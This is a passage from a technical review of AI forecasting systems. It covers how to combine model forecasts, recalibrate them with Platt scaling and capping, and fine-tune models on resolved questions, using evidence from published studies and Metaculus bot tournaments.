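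The study is even weaker evidence for ensembles. The twelve models' scores averaged about 0.23, and the median forecast improved on that by about 0.03. But GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, and two other models also beat the median. GPT-4's lead over most of the other models was not significant, and picking it after seeing the results is arguably unfair, though most people would have picked it in 2023 without seeing them. The other eleven models may have been too weak to improve on GPT-4, because the formula leaves little room for weaker models to help when errors overlap.

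The models also shared a bias that no average can remove. Their mean forecast was 57%, while 45% of the questions resolved Yes.

Douven points out that a panel of volunteers who forecast once is much easier to beat than an active prediction market. On 208 questions from Manifold, GPT-5.4 scored 0.347 without search. The market price from September 2024, around the model's stated training cutoff, scored 0.204 on the same questions, so the market's better (lower) score didn't depend on newer information.

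### Mean, median or log-odds

Schoenegger and colleagues used the median, as Metaculus does when it combines bots' yes-or-no forecasts. Other developers take the mean, or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. Another option is to average in log-odds. This means converting each probability with

logit *p* = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)],

averaging the results and converting back with σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). (This σ is the logistic function and has nothing to do with the σ² above.)

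The choice matters most when one forecast is far from the others. For example, four runs might give 90%, 92%, 95% and 97%, while a fifth gives 10% or 0.1% because the model misread the question.

| Method | Fifth run says 10% | Fifth run says 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 77% | 75% |
| Median | 92% | 92% |
| Trimmed mean | 92% | 92% |
| Log-odds mean | 85% | 70% |

The fifth run has no effect on the median or the trimmed mean. The log-odds mean is very sensitive to forecasts near 0% or 100%, because the step from 10% to 0.1% is large in log-odds. This sensitivity is useful if an extreme forecast reflects strong evidence, but it badly distorts the combined forecast if the extreme value comes from a bug.

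Taking the median can discard an outlier that is more accurate than the other forecasts. In Murphy's WorldAtlas example, the one run that noticed the point about the map images gave 28%, much closer to the truth than the average of 57%. The median's squared error can also exceed the average squared error of the individual runs, which the mean's never does. If three runs give 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 and the event happens, the median's squared error is 0.36, while the runs' average squared error is 0.24.

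Douven compared several of these methods on 94 Manifold questions that resolved after all of the models' training cutoffs. For the ten commercial models, the mean scored 0.312, the median 0.343 and the log-odds mean 0.360. All three did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25. The models had no search, many had knowledge about a year out of date, and they had to answer in at most 512 tokens. They were often confidently wrong, so the best method under those conditions is whichever stays closest to 50%. The ranking might well be different for a system with good search whose runs mostly agree but occasionally go wrong.

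Douven also had a program learn how much weight to give each of 15 models, using 160 earlier questions. The learned combination scored 0.241 on the 94 new questions, better than any single model and much better than the plain mean, which scored 0.313. He argues that the program exploited differences between the models' errors. The weights correlated at 0.48 with how independent a model's errors were and hardly at all with how accurate the model was.

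The program may have achieved most of this improvement by learning to discount confident answers. Answering 50% every time would have brought 0.063 of the 0.072 points. A formula that used only two of the models scored 0.243, nearly as good as the learned weights, and it can't produce a forecast below 27% or above 73%. A correlation of 0.48 across 15 models also falls just short of statistical significance. The differences between models probably do contain some information, since the learned combination ranked likely events above unlikely ones better than the mean did, but 94 questions are too few to show how much.

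### Letting a model settle the disagreement

Another model could read the conflicting forecasts and decide between them, which makes sense when they disagree about a fact. If three runs treat a bill as passed and two treat it as still in committee, the average of their forecasts is a bad answer either way, and one more search would settle the matter.

Without new information, models seem to combine forecasts less accurately than a simple average does. Schoenegger and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude 2 each make a forecast, then showed them the human crowd's median and invited them to revise. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's first forecast with the human median would have scored 0.13 and 0.14, and both differences from the revised forecasts were statistically significant. The models moved in the right direction, and moved further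 when the crowd was further away, but they didn't weight the two forecasts correctly. Alur and colleagues found something similar with a much newer model. Their supervisor, which combined the forecasts of ten agents, beat the plain average only when it could search.

### How many bots to combine

Metaculus can test larger bot teams because so many developers enter its tournaments. For spring 2026, it picked teams of different sizes using the same method as for its usual team of ten, and compared each with the Pro team. The best bot alone had a head-to-head score of −4.51. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. A team of four had the highest estimate, but the differences among these sizes were no larger than chance would produce. Scores got worse as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at around fifty bots.

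In the summer 2026 tournament, the team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the top ten, scoring −12.08 compared with −0.26 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the Pros gave 80% to what actually happened on a question, a score of −0.26 corresponds to a bot forecast of 79.8%, and −12.08 to one of about 71%.

Weaker bots are the obvious reason. Ordinary entrants largely determine the median of a large field, and the best ten have little influence on it. Many entrants are also similar. In spring, 62 of the 173 bots were Metaculus' own, built around the same prompt, so the crowd was less diverse than its size suggests. The median of a large, mixed group may also be too close to 50%, in which case a correction like the one described below would recover part of the loss.

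The gain from small teams is less certain than the loss from large ones. In spring, teams of two or more bots scored about 2.5 points higher than one bot, but the 95% interval for the ten-bot team's score extended 3.6 points either way. That interval doesn't rule out a real gain, because scores on the same questions move together, but one season of data isn't enough to establish one.

The bots compared much better with the Pros as a team than as individuals. Nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot on the spring leaderboard, yet the Pro team beat the bot team by only 1.25 points. The Pros scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Perhaps the bots gained more from being combined because they worked separately, while Pros in at least one earlier tournament could read and discuss one another's forecasts. Luck may also explain the result, since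 there were only 99 questions.

### Platt scaling

A system is well calibrated if the events it puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. If they happen 78% of the time, the developer can improve the score without touching the model, by raising those forecasts. Platt scaling does this with a formula that has two adjustable numbers:

*p*′ = σ(*a* · logit *p* + *b*).

With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, the logit of a 70% forecast is multiplied by 1.5, going from 0.847 to 1.271, which converts back to 78%. A forecast of 30% becomes 22%, and 50% stays the same. Values of *a* above 1 push forecasts away from 50%, and values below 1 pull them towards it. A positive *b* shifts every forecast towards Yes, and a negative *b* shifts it towards No. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.5, a forecast of 57% becomes 45%, which is about the correction needed for the silicon crowd's forecasts.

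The developer chooses the values of *a* and *b* that would have given the best log score on past questions, and should then test them on different questions. Fitting two numbers to several hundred questions is unlikely to overfit, but fitting them to thirty easily can. As long as *a* is positive, the formula keeps events in the same order of probability, so it can't make uninformative forecasts informative.

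The gain from recalibration depends on how miscalibrated the forecasts were. If events forecast at 70% happen 78% of the time, raising the forecasts to 78% improves their expected Brier score by (0.08)², or about 0.006. If the events happen 70% of the time, the same change worsens the score by the same amount.

Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025. This improved their Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions (p < 0.001 for both). A gain of 0.016 means that the bots' probabilities were typically off by about 13 percentage points, since 0.13² is about 0.017. The yes-or-no gain is larger than the 0.009 that Alur and colleagues got from their best search in a backtest, though the questions and systems were different. Alur and colleagues' final correction improved the score by 0.006, about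 the same as in the disputed 2024 claim by Phan and colleagues. Systems that are already well calibrated will gain less.

### Do models hedge?

Alur and colleagues apply a final correction that assumes models hedge. If they do, part of the reason may be that companies train them to express uncertainty and avoid bold claims, which could lead a model to give a probability below 95% even when 95% is justified. This explanation is plausible, but the effect of training is hard to separate from other causes.

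Averaging also produces hedged forecasts, even when the individual forecasters don't hedge. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, (7/3)² ≈ 5.4, and forecast 84%. Platt scaling with *a* = 2 also turns 70% into 84%. If both forecasters had read the same article, 70% would already be right, and the correction would make the forecast overconfident. The right value of *a* therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which is one reason to estimate it from past results.

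Many models are overconfident instead. Schoenegger and colleagues found overconfidence in most of their twelve models and in the combined forecast. Douven's models would have scored better by assigning equal probability to every outcome, and so would o3 in the live test where Alur and colleagues removed its access to search. Applying a correction with *a* = 1.5 to any of these systems would have made its forecasts worse. Hedging seems to be a feature of some well-informed systems that average several forecasts, so a correction tuned on one system can't safely be used on another, or on the same system after its model or news source changes.

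### Capping

A cap is a cruder correction. The developer sets limits, say 3% and 97%, and the program moves any forecast outside them to the nearest limit. This barely worsens the score when the model is right, and under a log score it greatly reduces the penalty when the model is wrong.

Suppose a bot would forecast 99.9%, but a cap lowers the forecast to 97%. If the event happens, the cap lowers the bot's peer score by 100 × ln(0.999/0.97) ≈ 2.9 points. If it doesn't happen, the cap raises the score by 100 × ln(0.03/0.001) ≈ 340 points, because the bot gave the actual outcome a probability of 3% instead of 0.1%. The cap improves the average score if more than about one in 116 such forecasts is wrong, which is very likely for a bot that sometimes mistakes an open question for a resolved one.

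Under the Brier score, the same cap reduces the bot's penalty by 0.057 when it is wrong and increases it by 0.0009 when it is right. The break-even error rate is a little higher, at one in 65, and a single badly wrong forecast can't ruin a bot's score for the season. Capping is therefore mainly useful in Metaculus-style tournaments.

In Metaculus' autumn 2025 survey of bot makers, 38% of the prize winners said they capped their forecasts, and among winners capping had a correlation of 0.48 with the score (p = 0.005). The sample is small, though. Among the top 15 winners, 47% capped their forecasts, compared with 29% of the lower half, which would fit seven bots and five, respectively. The survey also asked about many other features, and the strongest of many correlations usually overstates the true relationship.

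A median of five runs already protects against a single outlier, so capping the forecast helps most when all the runs make the same error, for example because they all read the same misleading news summary. The cap should come last, because Platt scaling with *a* = 1.5 would turn a capped 97% back into 99.5%.

### Is it fair to recalibrate only the model?

Phan and colleagues' system, whose performance is disputed, beat the human crowd only after a correction that wasn't applied to the crowd's forecasts. Whether the comparison is fair depends on the claim it is meant to support. Somebody choosing between the system's published forecast and the crowd's published median only needs to know which is more accurate. For that purpose, the correction is part of the system, just as its search is, and the crowd doesn't need to be given either.

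But the claim was about forecasting ability, and comparing a corrected AI forecast with an uncorrected crowd median is not a fair test of that. A crowd median also combines the forecasts of people with different information, so it may be too cautious for the same reason as an average of models. Anyone with a record of past questions could easily correct it too. If the correction is worth 0.006 and the winning margin is 0.002, the result mostly reflects which side was corrected. Alur and colleagues handled this better by also correcting the superforecasters' forecasts.

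The same question comes up within the elicitation gap, where the bare model's forecasts are uncorrected. In the live test by Alur and colleagues, replacing every forecast made without search with a forecast of 50% would have closed about 43% of the accuracy gap between forecasts made with and without search. To do this in advance, a developer would need to know that the model was badly overconfident without search, which they could learn from a few dozen resolved questions for very little money. A bare model with its own fitted correction would be a better baseline for measuring what search adds.

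## Fine-tuning on resolved questions

Platt scaling only adjusts a model's forecasts, while fine-tuning has to improve the reasoning that produces them. This is hard because a yes-or-no outcome doesn't show what a good forecast would have been beforehand, or what reasoning would have led to it. Researchers first dealt with this by training models to imitate the reasoning behind forecasts that had scored well. Since 2025, most have used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own forecasts and is trained to favor those that score best.

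### Imitating forecasts that beat the crowd

Karger and colleagues borrowed their search method from a system that also included a fine-tuned model. To build that system, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, collected 5,516 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms. They used 3,762 for training, 840 for choosing settings and 914 for the final test. The training questions had all resolved before June 2023, and the test questions all opened later.

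For each training question, GPT-4 Preview and Claude 2.1 each made forecasts from two sets of news articles with four prompts, for a total of 16 forecasts. Halawi and colleagues kept a forecast, with its reasoning, only if it was closer to the outcome than the human crowd's forecast from the same date.

Selecting forecasts this way favours bold forecasts that happened to be right. Suppose the crowd's forecast is 60% and the event happens. A forecast of 90% beats the crowd's, but it may have been overconfident. Halawi and colleagues therefore discarded any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and averaged the rest with the crowd's before training, so the model was partly learning to forecast like the crowd. In this example, they would drop the 90% forecast and turn a 70% forecast into a training target of 65%.

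Of 73,632 pieces of reasoning, 13,253 passed. Halawi and colleagues used only the most recent 6,000 for training because their budget was limited. They fine-tuned an older version of GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-4 Preview. The reasoning it was trained on came from GPT-4 Preview and a competitor's model. The full system combined three forecasts from the fine-tuned model with three from GPT-4 Preview.

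| Set-up | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview, bare | 0.208 |
| The system without news or fine-tuning | 0.206 |
| The system with news, without fine-tuning | 0.186 |
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |

(The caption to the ablation gives the crowd's score as 0.146, which is actually the score of the system and the crowd combined.)

The elicitation gap was 0.029 in total, about as large as the remaining gap between the system and the crowd. News accounted for 0.020 of the elicitation gap and fine-tuning for 0.007. These results come from a backtest with date-filtered news, so leakage may have inflated the contribution of news.

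The contribution of fine-tuning is also hard to isolate. Some of the 0.007 may come from combining two different models. On its own, the fine-tuned model scored 0.182 with news, only 0.004 better than GPT-4 Preview. But without news or training, the older GPT-4 was about 0.01 worse than GPT-4 Preview, so training may have improved it by more than 0.004. The older model's score with news but without training would settle this, but Halawi and colleagues don't report it.

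They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, on all 13,253 examples. It scored 0.183, almost the same as the fine-tuned GPT-4, although no version of GPT-3.5 had scored better than 0.237 on its own.

### Learning from outcomes directly

Imitation needs a crowd forecast to compare with, and few questions have one. Reinforcement learning needs only questions and outcomes, and a program can produce both from old news. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, give a clear example. They work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that offers a platform for generating such data. Their method works like this:

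1. The developers collect news articles up to some date, such as October 1, 2024. A language model reads them and writes a yes-or-no question about an event expected to resolve after that date.
2. A second model reads later news and records whether the event happened. The developers discard questions that it can't settle with high confidence.
3. The model in training gets the question and news from before the date. It writes four separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability.
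4. A program scores each probability against the outcome with a proper scoring rule, in this case the log score.
5. The program subtracts the average score of the four forecasts from each one's score. The result is that forecast's "advantage".
6. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights. Chains of reasoning with a positive advantage become slightly more likely, and those with a negative advantage less likely.

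The last two steps use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO does not score individual sentences of the reasoning, so a chain that reaches the right number for a bad reason gets the same reward as one that reaches it for a good reason.

Suppose the four forecasts are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the event happens. Their log scores are −1.61, −0.92, −0.51 and −0.22, which average −0.81. Subtracting this average from each score gives the advantages in the second column. The third column shows the advantages if the event had not happened, and the last column shows the average advantage over many such events with a true chance of 60%.

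| Forecast | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average at a true chance of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.79 | +0.59 | −0.24 |
| 0.4 | −0.10 | +0.30 | +0.06 |
| 0.6 | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.14 |
| 0.8 | +0.59 | −0.79 | +0.04 |

Subtracting the average score keeps surprising events from distorting the training. If four forecasts range from 5% to 20% and the event happens, all four score badly, but the 20% forecast still gets a positive advantage because it scored above the average.

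Developers can also use the Brier score as the reward. The forecasting company Mantic found that this made training more stable, possibly because the Brier score limits how much a single badly wrong forecast can influence an update.

### Why one outcome teaches so little

In the example, 0.6 is the right forecast and has the highest average advantage, as a proper scoring rule guarantees. But it doesn't have the highest advantage on any single question, so training favours 0.8 most if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't.

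The right forecast reliably outscores a forecast of 0.8 only over many questions. It scores 0.10 higher on average, but on a single question it scores either 0.29 lower or 0.69 higher. With that much variation, the average lead takes about 85 similar questions to reach twice its standard error. Mathematics problems don't have this difficulty, because the correct answer earns the reward every time.

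Sampling more forecasts per question doesn't reduce this kind of noise, since they are all scored against the same outcome. The developer needs more questions, or questions on which bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer by luck.

An Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), tested the effect of this noise in isolation. Levy trained three versions of a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. The first version was rewarded for closeness to the true answer. For the second, Levy treated the answer as a probability and drew a random outcome. If the answer was 60, the model was told 100 with a probability of 60% and 0 otherwise, just as a forecaster sees only whether an event happened. The third was rewarded only for using the right format.

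After training on 512 problems, the first version answered about 75% correctly and the format-only version about 67.5%. The version trained on random outcomes averaged about 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. At this scale, training on single outcomes was no better than training with no feedback about the answer.

Levy later added a note that a flaw in the standard algorithm weakens his results on outcome-based training. The original GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec showed in 2025 that this division makes models overconfident when outcomes are random.

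For example, if many forecasts lie close to 80%, for events that happen 80% of the time, a small difference between two forecasts changes the log score four times as much when the event doesn't happen. This is because going from 20% to 19% is a larger proportional change than going from 80% to 81%. The scores are therefore four times as spread out for non-events, and dividing by the spread makes each non-event's effect on training four times weaker. Training then behaves as if the odds were 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, which corresponds to a probability of 94%. Once the forecasts approach 94%, the distortion grows and pushes them closer to certainty.

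*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this analysis to questions with several possible answers and tested it by training the same model with and without the division. Dividing made the Brier and log scores significantly worse, whichever of the two was used as the reward. It did not significantly change how often the model's most likely answer was correct, so a developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss the mistake.

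### Small models that match larger ones

Lightning Rod Labs first used a method between imitation and reinforcement learning. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, each with 14 billion parameters, write pairs of forecasts on the same question. They then trained each model to prefer the reasoning whose forecast was closer to the outcome. This improved accuracy by 7–10%, making the models about as accurate as GPT-4o.

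As a control, Turtel and colleagues also trained copies with the labels shuffled, so that the forecast labelled "better" in each pair was chosen at random. The properly trained models beat these copies by 7–10% as well, so the improvement came from training on the outcomes and not merely from more practice at writing forecasts.

Later studies mostly use reinforcement learning. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), from the same group, trained the small DeepSeek-R1 on about 100,000 questions. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b and described the work in early 2026 in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines, which sells the training service Mantic used. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters.

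| Study and base model | Training questions | Test | Before | After | Larger or commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*: DeepSeek-R1 14B | 100,000 | Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | o1: 0.202 |
| *Future-as-Label*: Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B: 0.211 |
| The same | 5,120 | 500 generated from news | 0.243 | 0.198 | Qwen3-235B: 0.226 |
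| *ALPHABET*: GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 | 230 events from Polymarket | 0.731 | 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.624 |
| The same | 1,028 | 343 from FutureX | 0.612 | 0.528 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.497 |
| Mantic: gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 | Metaculus, spring 2025 | 38.6 | 45.8 | Gemini 3 Pro: just under 45.8 |

All of these tests are backtests. The first three rows give ordinary Brier scores. The *ALPHABET* rows use the multi-option version, which runs from 0 to 2, so they can't be compared with the others. Mantic's row gives the baseline score, on which higher is better. The improvement in Mantic's score means the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the actual outcome rose from about 65% to 69%.

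In every row, fine-tuning brought an open model close to a stronger one or past it, though some of these comparisons make the trained model look better than it is. In the first row, the trained model's score combines seven runs, while o1's score is for the model alone. Another trained version, not labeled as combining seven runs, scored 0.192, and its lead over o1 was not statistically significant. Neither version came close to the market's score of 0.151.

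Matching Claude Sonnet 4.6 also does not mean matching the best models. In the original Forecast-Dojo test, which used the same 230 events, GPT-5.5 scored 0.564 with tools and the market scored 0.498. The news archives may have differed, but a 0.06 difference from GPT-5.5 is probably too large for that to explain. After training, GLM-4.5-Air's log score was still 0.40 worse than the market's, compared with 0.73 worse before.

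### How much of the gain is better calibration?

Qwen3-32B's initial score of 0.247 on the Metaculus questions is about what a forecast of 50% on every question would have scored. Part of the problem was poor calibration. Turtel and colleagues sorted the model's forecasts into ten groups by stated probability and compared each group's mean forecast with how often the events happened. The difference averaged 22 percentage points before training and 10 points after.

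Recalibration without any training would have removed much of this error. Shifting each group's forecasts by the group's average error would have improved the Brier score by at least 0.2175² ≈ 0.047, about 70% of the 0.068 gained through fine-tuning. On the generated questions, the same calculation gives two-thirds.

This correction uses hindsight, and one fitted on earlier questions would achieve somewhat less. Corrected in the same way, the larger model, Qwen3-235B, would score 0.175 or better on the Metaculus questions, ahead of the trained model's uncorrected 0.179. The trained model would reach 0.168 or better if it were corrected too. *Future-as-Label* compares its trained model with repeated runs and with the larger model, but not with a corrected version of either. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning works, but weaker evidence that a two-number correction wouldn't have achieved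 most of the improvement.

Ye and colleagues separated the two effects more directly. They saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air had found before and after training, then had both versions of the model forecast from each set without tools.

| Who forecasts | From articles the untrained model found | From articles the trained model found | From no articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
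| Trained model | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

The articles that the trained model found improved the score by about 0.015, whether the trained or the untrained version read them. They also improved the scores of GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 0.011 and 0.012 respectively, so the trained model had found more useful evidence. Given the same articles, the trained version scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. Roughly four-fifths of the improvement in this experiment therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately.

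Some of that improvement came from giving more sensible probabilities in general, since the trained model was also 0.035 better without any articles. The rest suggests that it had learned to get more out of the articles.

Training improved the score less in this experiment (from 0.702 to 0.628) than when each version did its own research (from 0.731 to 0.626). Almost all of the difference arises because the untrained model forecast better from a fixed set of articles than after its own search. It may have lost track of the task or given unusable answers during long searches. A better scaffold can also fix some of these problems. The untrained model's score improved from 0.731 to 0.671 when Ye and colleagues put it into Murphy's scaffold, which keeps a written belief state. That improvement was more than half as large as the one from training on these events, but less than a quarter as large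 on FutureX.

### Training doesn't replace research

In Mantic's system, one set of agents researches a question and a separate model makes the forecast from their summary. For a question about whether something will happen by a certain date, the model describes several scenarios, each with a curve for when the event might happen, and a program combines them into a probability. Mantic trained only the forecasting model, and did the research for all the training questions beforehand.

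Training raised the score by 7 points with research and the scenario tool, but by only 3 without them. Without them, the trained model never caught up with an untrained gpt-oss-120b that had both. The order of importance is the same as in the 2024 ablation by Halawi and colleagues, but here good research also seems to make training more effective. This makes sense if training mostly teaches a model how far to trust evidence, because the model can learn little about that from prompts that contain no evidence.

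If the developer does the research beforehand, the model gets no practice at searching. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a model called OpenForecaster, which was trained this way on fixed sets of articles. Ye and colleagues applied the same method to GLM-4.5-Air and then let it search for itself. It used its tools 8.3 times per forecast, down from 12.4 before training. Its score on the Polymarket events got worse, from 0.731 to 0.765, though it improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on FutureX. The lack of search practice may explain the worse Polymarket score. However, Ye and colleagues were testing a competing method in a setting it wasn't designed for, so their results don't show how well OpenForecaster itself forecasts.

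The paper's own method trains searching and forecasting together. The model forecasts each event on several dates before it resolves and gets a reward for each forecast. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. Training on all the dates instead of one per event improved the score from 0.668 to 0.626, with the largest advantage for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. Letting the model keep notes from one date to the next did not help.

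### Better questions and better rewards

A model that reasons poorly will often answer a yes-or-no question correctly by luck, and training will then reinforce the poor reasoning. Chandak and colleagues tried to avoid this with open-ended questions, such as who the Ukrainian parliament would confirm as prime minister by July 17, 2025. A model is very unlikely to guess the correct answer, Yulia Svyrydenko, by luck.

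The training questions came from about 248,000 news articles. One model wrote three questions per article, and another discarded those that were ambiguous or about the past. Over 40% of the remaining questions still contained the answer in their text. A rewriting step and a simple text search removed these leaks, and after further filtering, about 52,000 questions were left. Training on the unfiltered questions made the model worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

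The results also depended on the choice of reward. The model names one answer and gives a probability *q* that it is right. It scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and −*q*² if it is wrong. This is a version of the Brier score on which higher is better, and an answer given with zero confidence always scores 0. When Chandak and colleagues used this score alone as the reward, the model learned to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. It had little to gain from naming an unlikely answer, since a correct answer given with 5% confidence earns only about 0.1. Adding one point for every correct answer reduced the "Unknown" answers to about 4% and made the model more accurate.

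To compare question types, Qwen3-8B was trained separately on 20,000 open-ended questions and 20,000 yes-or-no questions. Its score on open-ended validation questions rose from −0.009 to 0.086 after open-ended training, but only to 0.004 after yes-or-no training. Open-ended training did not improve its performance on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The final OpenForecaster model, also based on Qwen3-8B, was therefore trained on the 52,000 open-ended questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions.

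In a backtest on 302 open-ended questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a model about 15 times its size, although several larger models gave the right answer more often. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the most common kind in forecasting tournaments, OpenForecaster beat DeepSeek-R1 but did clearly worse than gpt-oss-120b.

Training also had side effects. A forecaster who gives an event 70% should give its opposite 30%. OpenForecaster broke this rule by more than the untrained model did, with average violations 46% larger, even though it became more consistent in most other respects. (The main text claims an overall improvement of 44% on one measure of consistency, but the detailed results give 15%.)

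### Market prices as the target

Levy trained small Qwen models to match current market prices instead of outcomes, which are noisy. If a prediction market puts an event at 17%, the model gets the highest reward for forecasting 17%, whether or not the event happens. He used the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading and gave the models a short news summary for each.

Like the score in Wilson's prompt search, this one measures agreement with other people's forecasts, not accuracy. It is the log score the model could expect if the market price were exactly right, and higher is better. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from −1.661 to −0.415. The versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters reached −0.305 and −0.406. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62 with the same summaries.

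The tiny model's win over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less impressive than it sounds, because Claude scored only slightly better than −0.693, the score for a constant forecast of 50%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model would have made over three-quarters of its improvement by answering 50% to every question. It may have gained much of the rest by learning how likely the events in Polymarket questions generally are. If the average price were 10%, for example, a model that always said 10% would score −0.33, about as well as the best of the trained models.

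Levy instead thinks the three sizes ended up so close together because the short summaries contained too little information for a larger model to use its advantage. When he provided longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small trained models did. The summaries could also be wrong. One concluded that Israel and Iran had broken their ceasefire in the way the question required, and the trained model answered 100% while the market stood near zero.

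Levy had first tried training on outcomes, with questions from Manifold and Metaculus and a tool for reading old versions of Wikipedia articles. Those models ended up answering 50% to every question. Other researchers have since made outcome training work, generally with larger models and many more questions, and without the division by the standard deviation. Training on market prices still takes far fewer questions. But it rewards the model for copying the market even where the market is wrong, so it can't teach the model to beat the price.

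### Cleaner tests and live tests

Mantic's training data may have leaked answers to its test questions. The training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, and the test questions come from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025. The research summary for a training question from autumn 2025 could easily mention how an event in May had turned out. Only Mantic's model could have benefited, because the commercial models in the comparison all had knowledge cutoffs before the tournament began. The effect may be small, since reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to memorise facts, but Mantic's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is also small.

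Ye and colleagues had the cleanest design, because their training events all came after the base model's release and their test events came after the training events. Qwen3, which both Turtel and Chandak used, has no published training cutoff. It came out in April 2025, so its training data may include news about the earliest test questions in *Future-as-Label*, which date from February. Its score of 0.247 before fine-tuning suggests that it had not memorized many of the answers.

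None of these studies reports a live test of a fine-tuned model against the outcomes of events. Mantic's system beat the community prediction and most of the professional forecasters in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup, but it used ordinary commercial models at the time. A live comparison would be feasible, since detecting a gain the size of Mantic's would take between about 100 and 550 questions, depending on how much the scores vary. That gain, 7.2 baseline points, is equivalent to about 5 peer-score points per question, because the two scores use different logarithms. It is within the range by which the best bots of autumn 2025 beat plain bots that used the same model.

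Training could also move to live questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an environment in which agents research unresolved questions and receive their reward once the outcomes are known. This rules out leaked outcomes, but the model can't learn from a question until it resolves.

### The strongest closed models

Halawi and colleagues had to fine-tune an older version of GPT-4, and the other studies used open models. These studies therefore don't show how much fine-tuning would improve the strongest commercial models of 2026.

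Fine-tuning may help stronger models less. The models that improved most generally started out weak. Llama 3.1 8B, which had not previously been through reinforcement learning, gained 25 percentage points in accuracy when trained on Chandak and colleagues' data, and Qwen3-32B started no better than a coin flip. If most of the gain comes from better use of probabilities, a model that already uses them well has less to learn.

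But Mantic's results suggest that a fine-tuned model can improve accuracy even when combined with the best commercial models of the time. The most accurate combination of five forecasts from the models Mantic tested used two from the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Removing Grok 4 reduced accuracy the most, followed by removing the fine-tuned model, while the others were easy to replace. In combinations of three models, the fine-tuned one received about half of the weight.

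GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made similar forecasts, so combining them added little. The fine-tuned model was about as accurate as they were but made different errors. Mantic appears to have chosen the combination's weights on the same questions it used to measure the result, which makes the combination look somewhat better than it would on new questions.

Fine-tuning a small model for forecasting is fairly cheap. Levy trained his models in two to three hours on a single high-end graphics processor. OpenForecaster's final training run took about 1,000 processor-hours, and generating its training questions cost about $2,200. The experiments behind it took roughly 20,000 processor-hours in total, so anyone who can reuse the published data and settings avoids most of the expense. Chandak and colleagues, Turtel and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues have all made their models and data public. The company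 behind a closed model could train it the same way at any time.

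## How far complete systems beat the same models used simply

Most of the gains described so far come from backtests that changed one part of a system at a time, but developers who enter live tournaments combine many of these parts. Metaculus' simple bots are a baseline for these combined systems because they answer the same questions with one news search, one prompt and five forecasts.

### The autumn 2025 comparison

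The most closely matched comparison of elaborate and simple bots comes from Metaculus' autumn 2025 tournament, which had 134 entrants. Metaculus found that the top five scaffolded bots running GPT-5 beat its simple GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question.

On a yes-or-no question, a 5-point lead means giving the actual outcome a probability about 5% higher in relative terms, and an 11-point lead means about 12% higher. If the simple bot typically gave the actual outcome a 60% probability, the elaborate bots gave it between 63% and 67%.

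The range from 5 to 11 may not reflect real differences between the five systems. In the following season, the 95% intervals of the top ten bots were about 8.5 points wide on average, which implies a standard error of about 2.2 points. If five equally good bots had independent errors of that size, the best would typically finish about 5 points ahead of the worst. Both ends of the range are also probably a little too high, because Metaculus picked these bots after seeing which had scored best.

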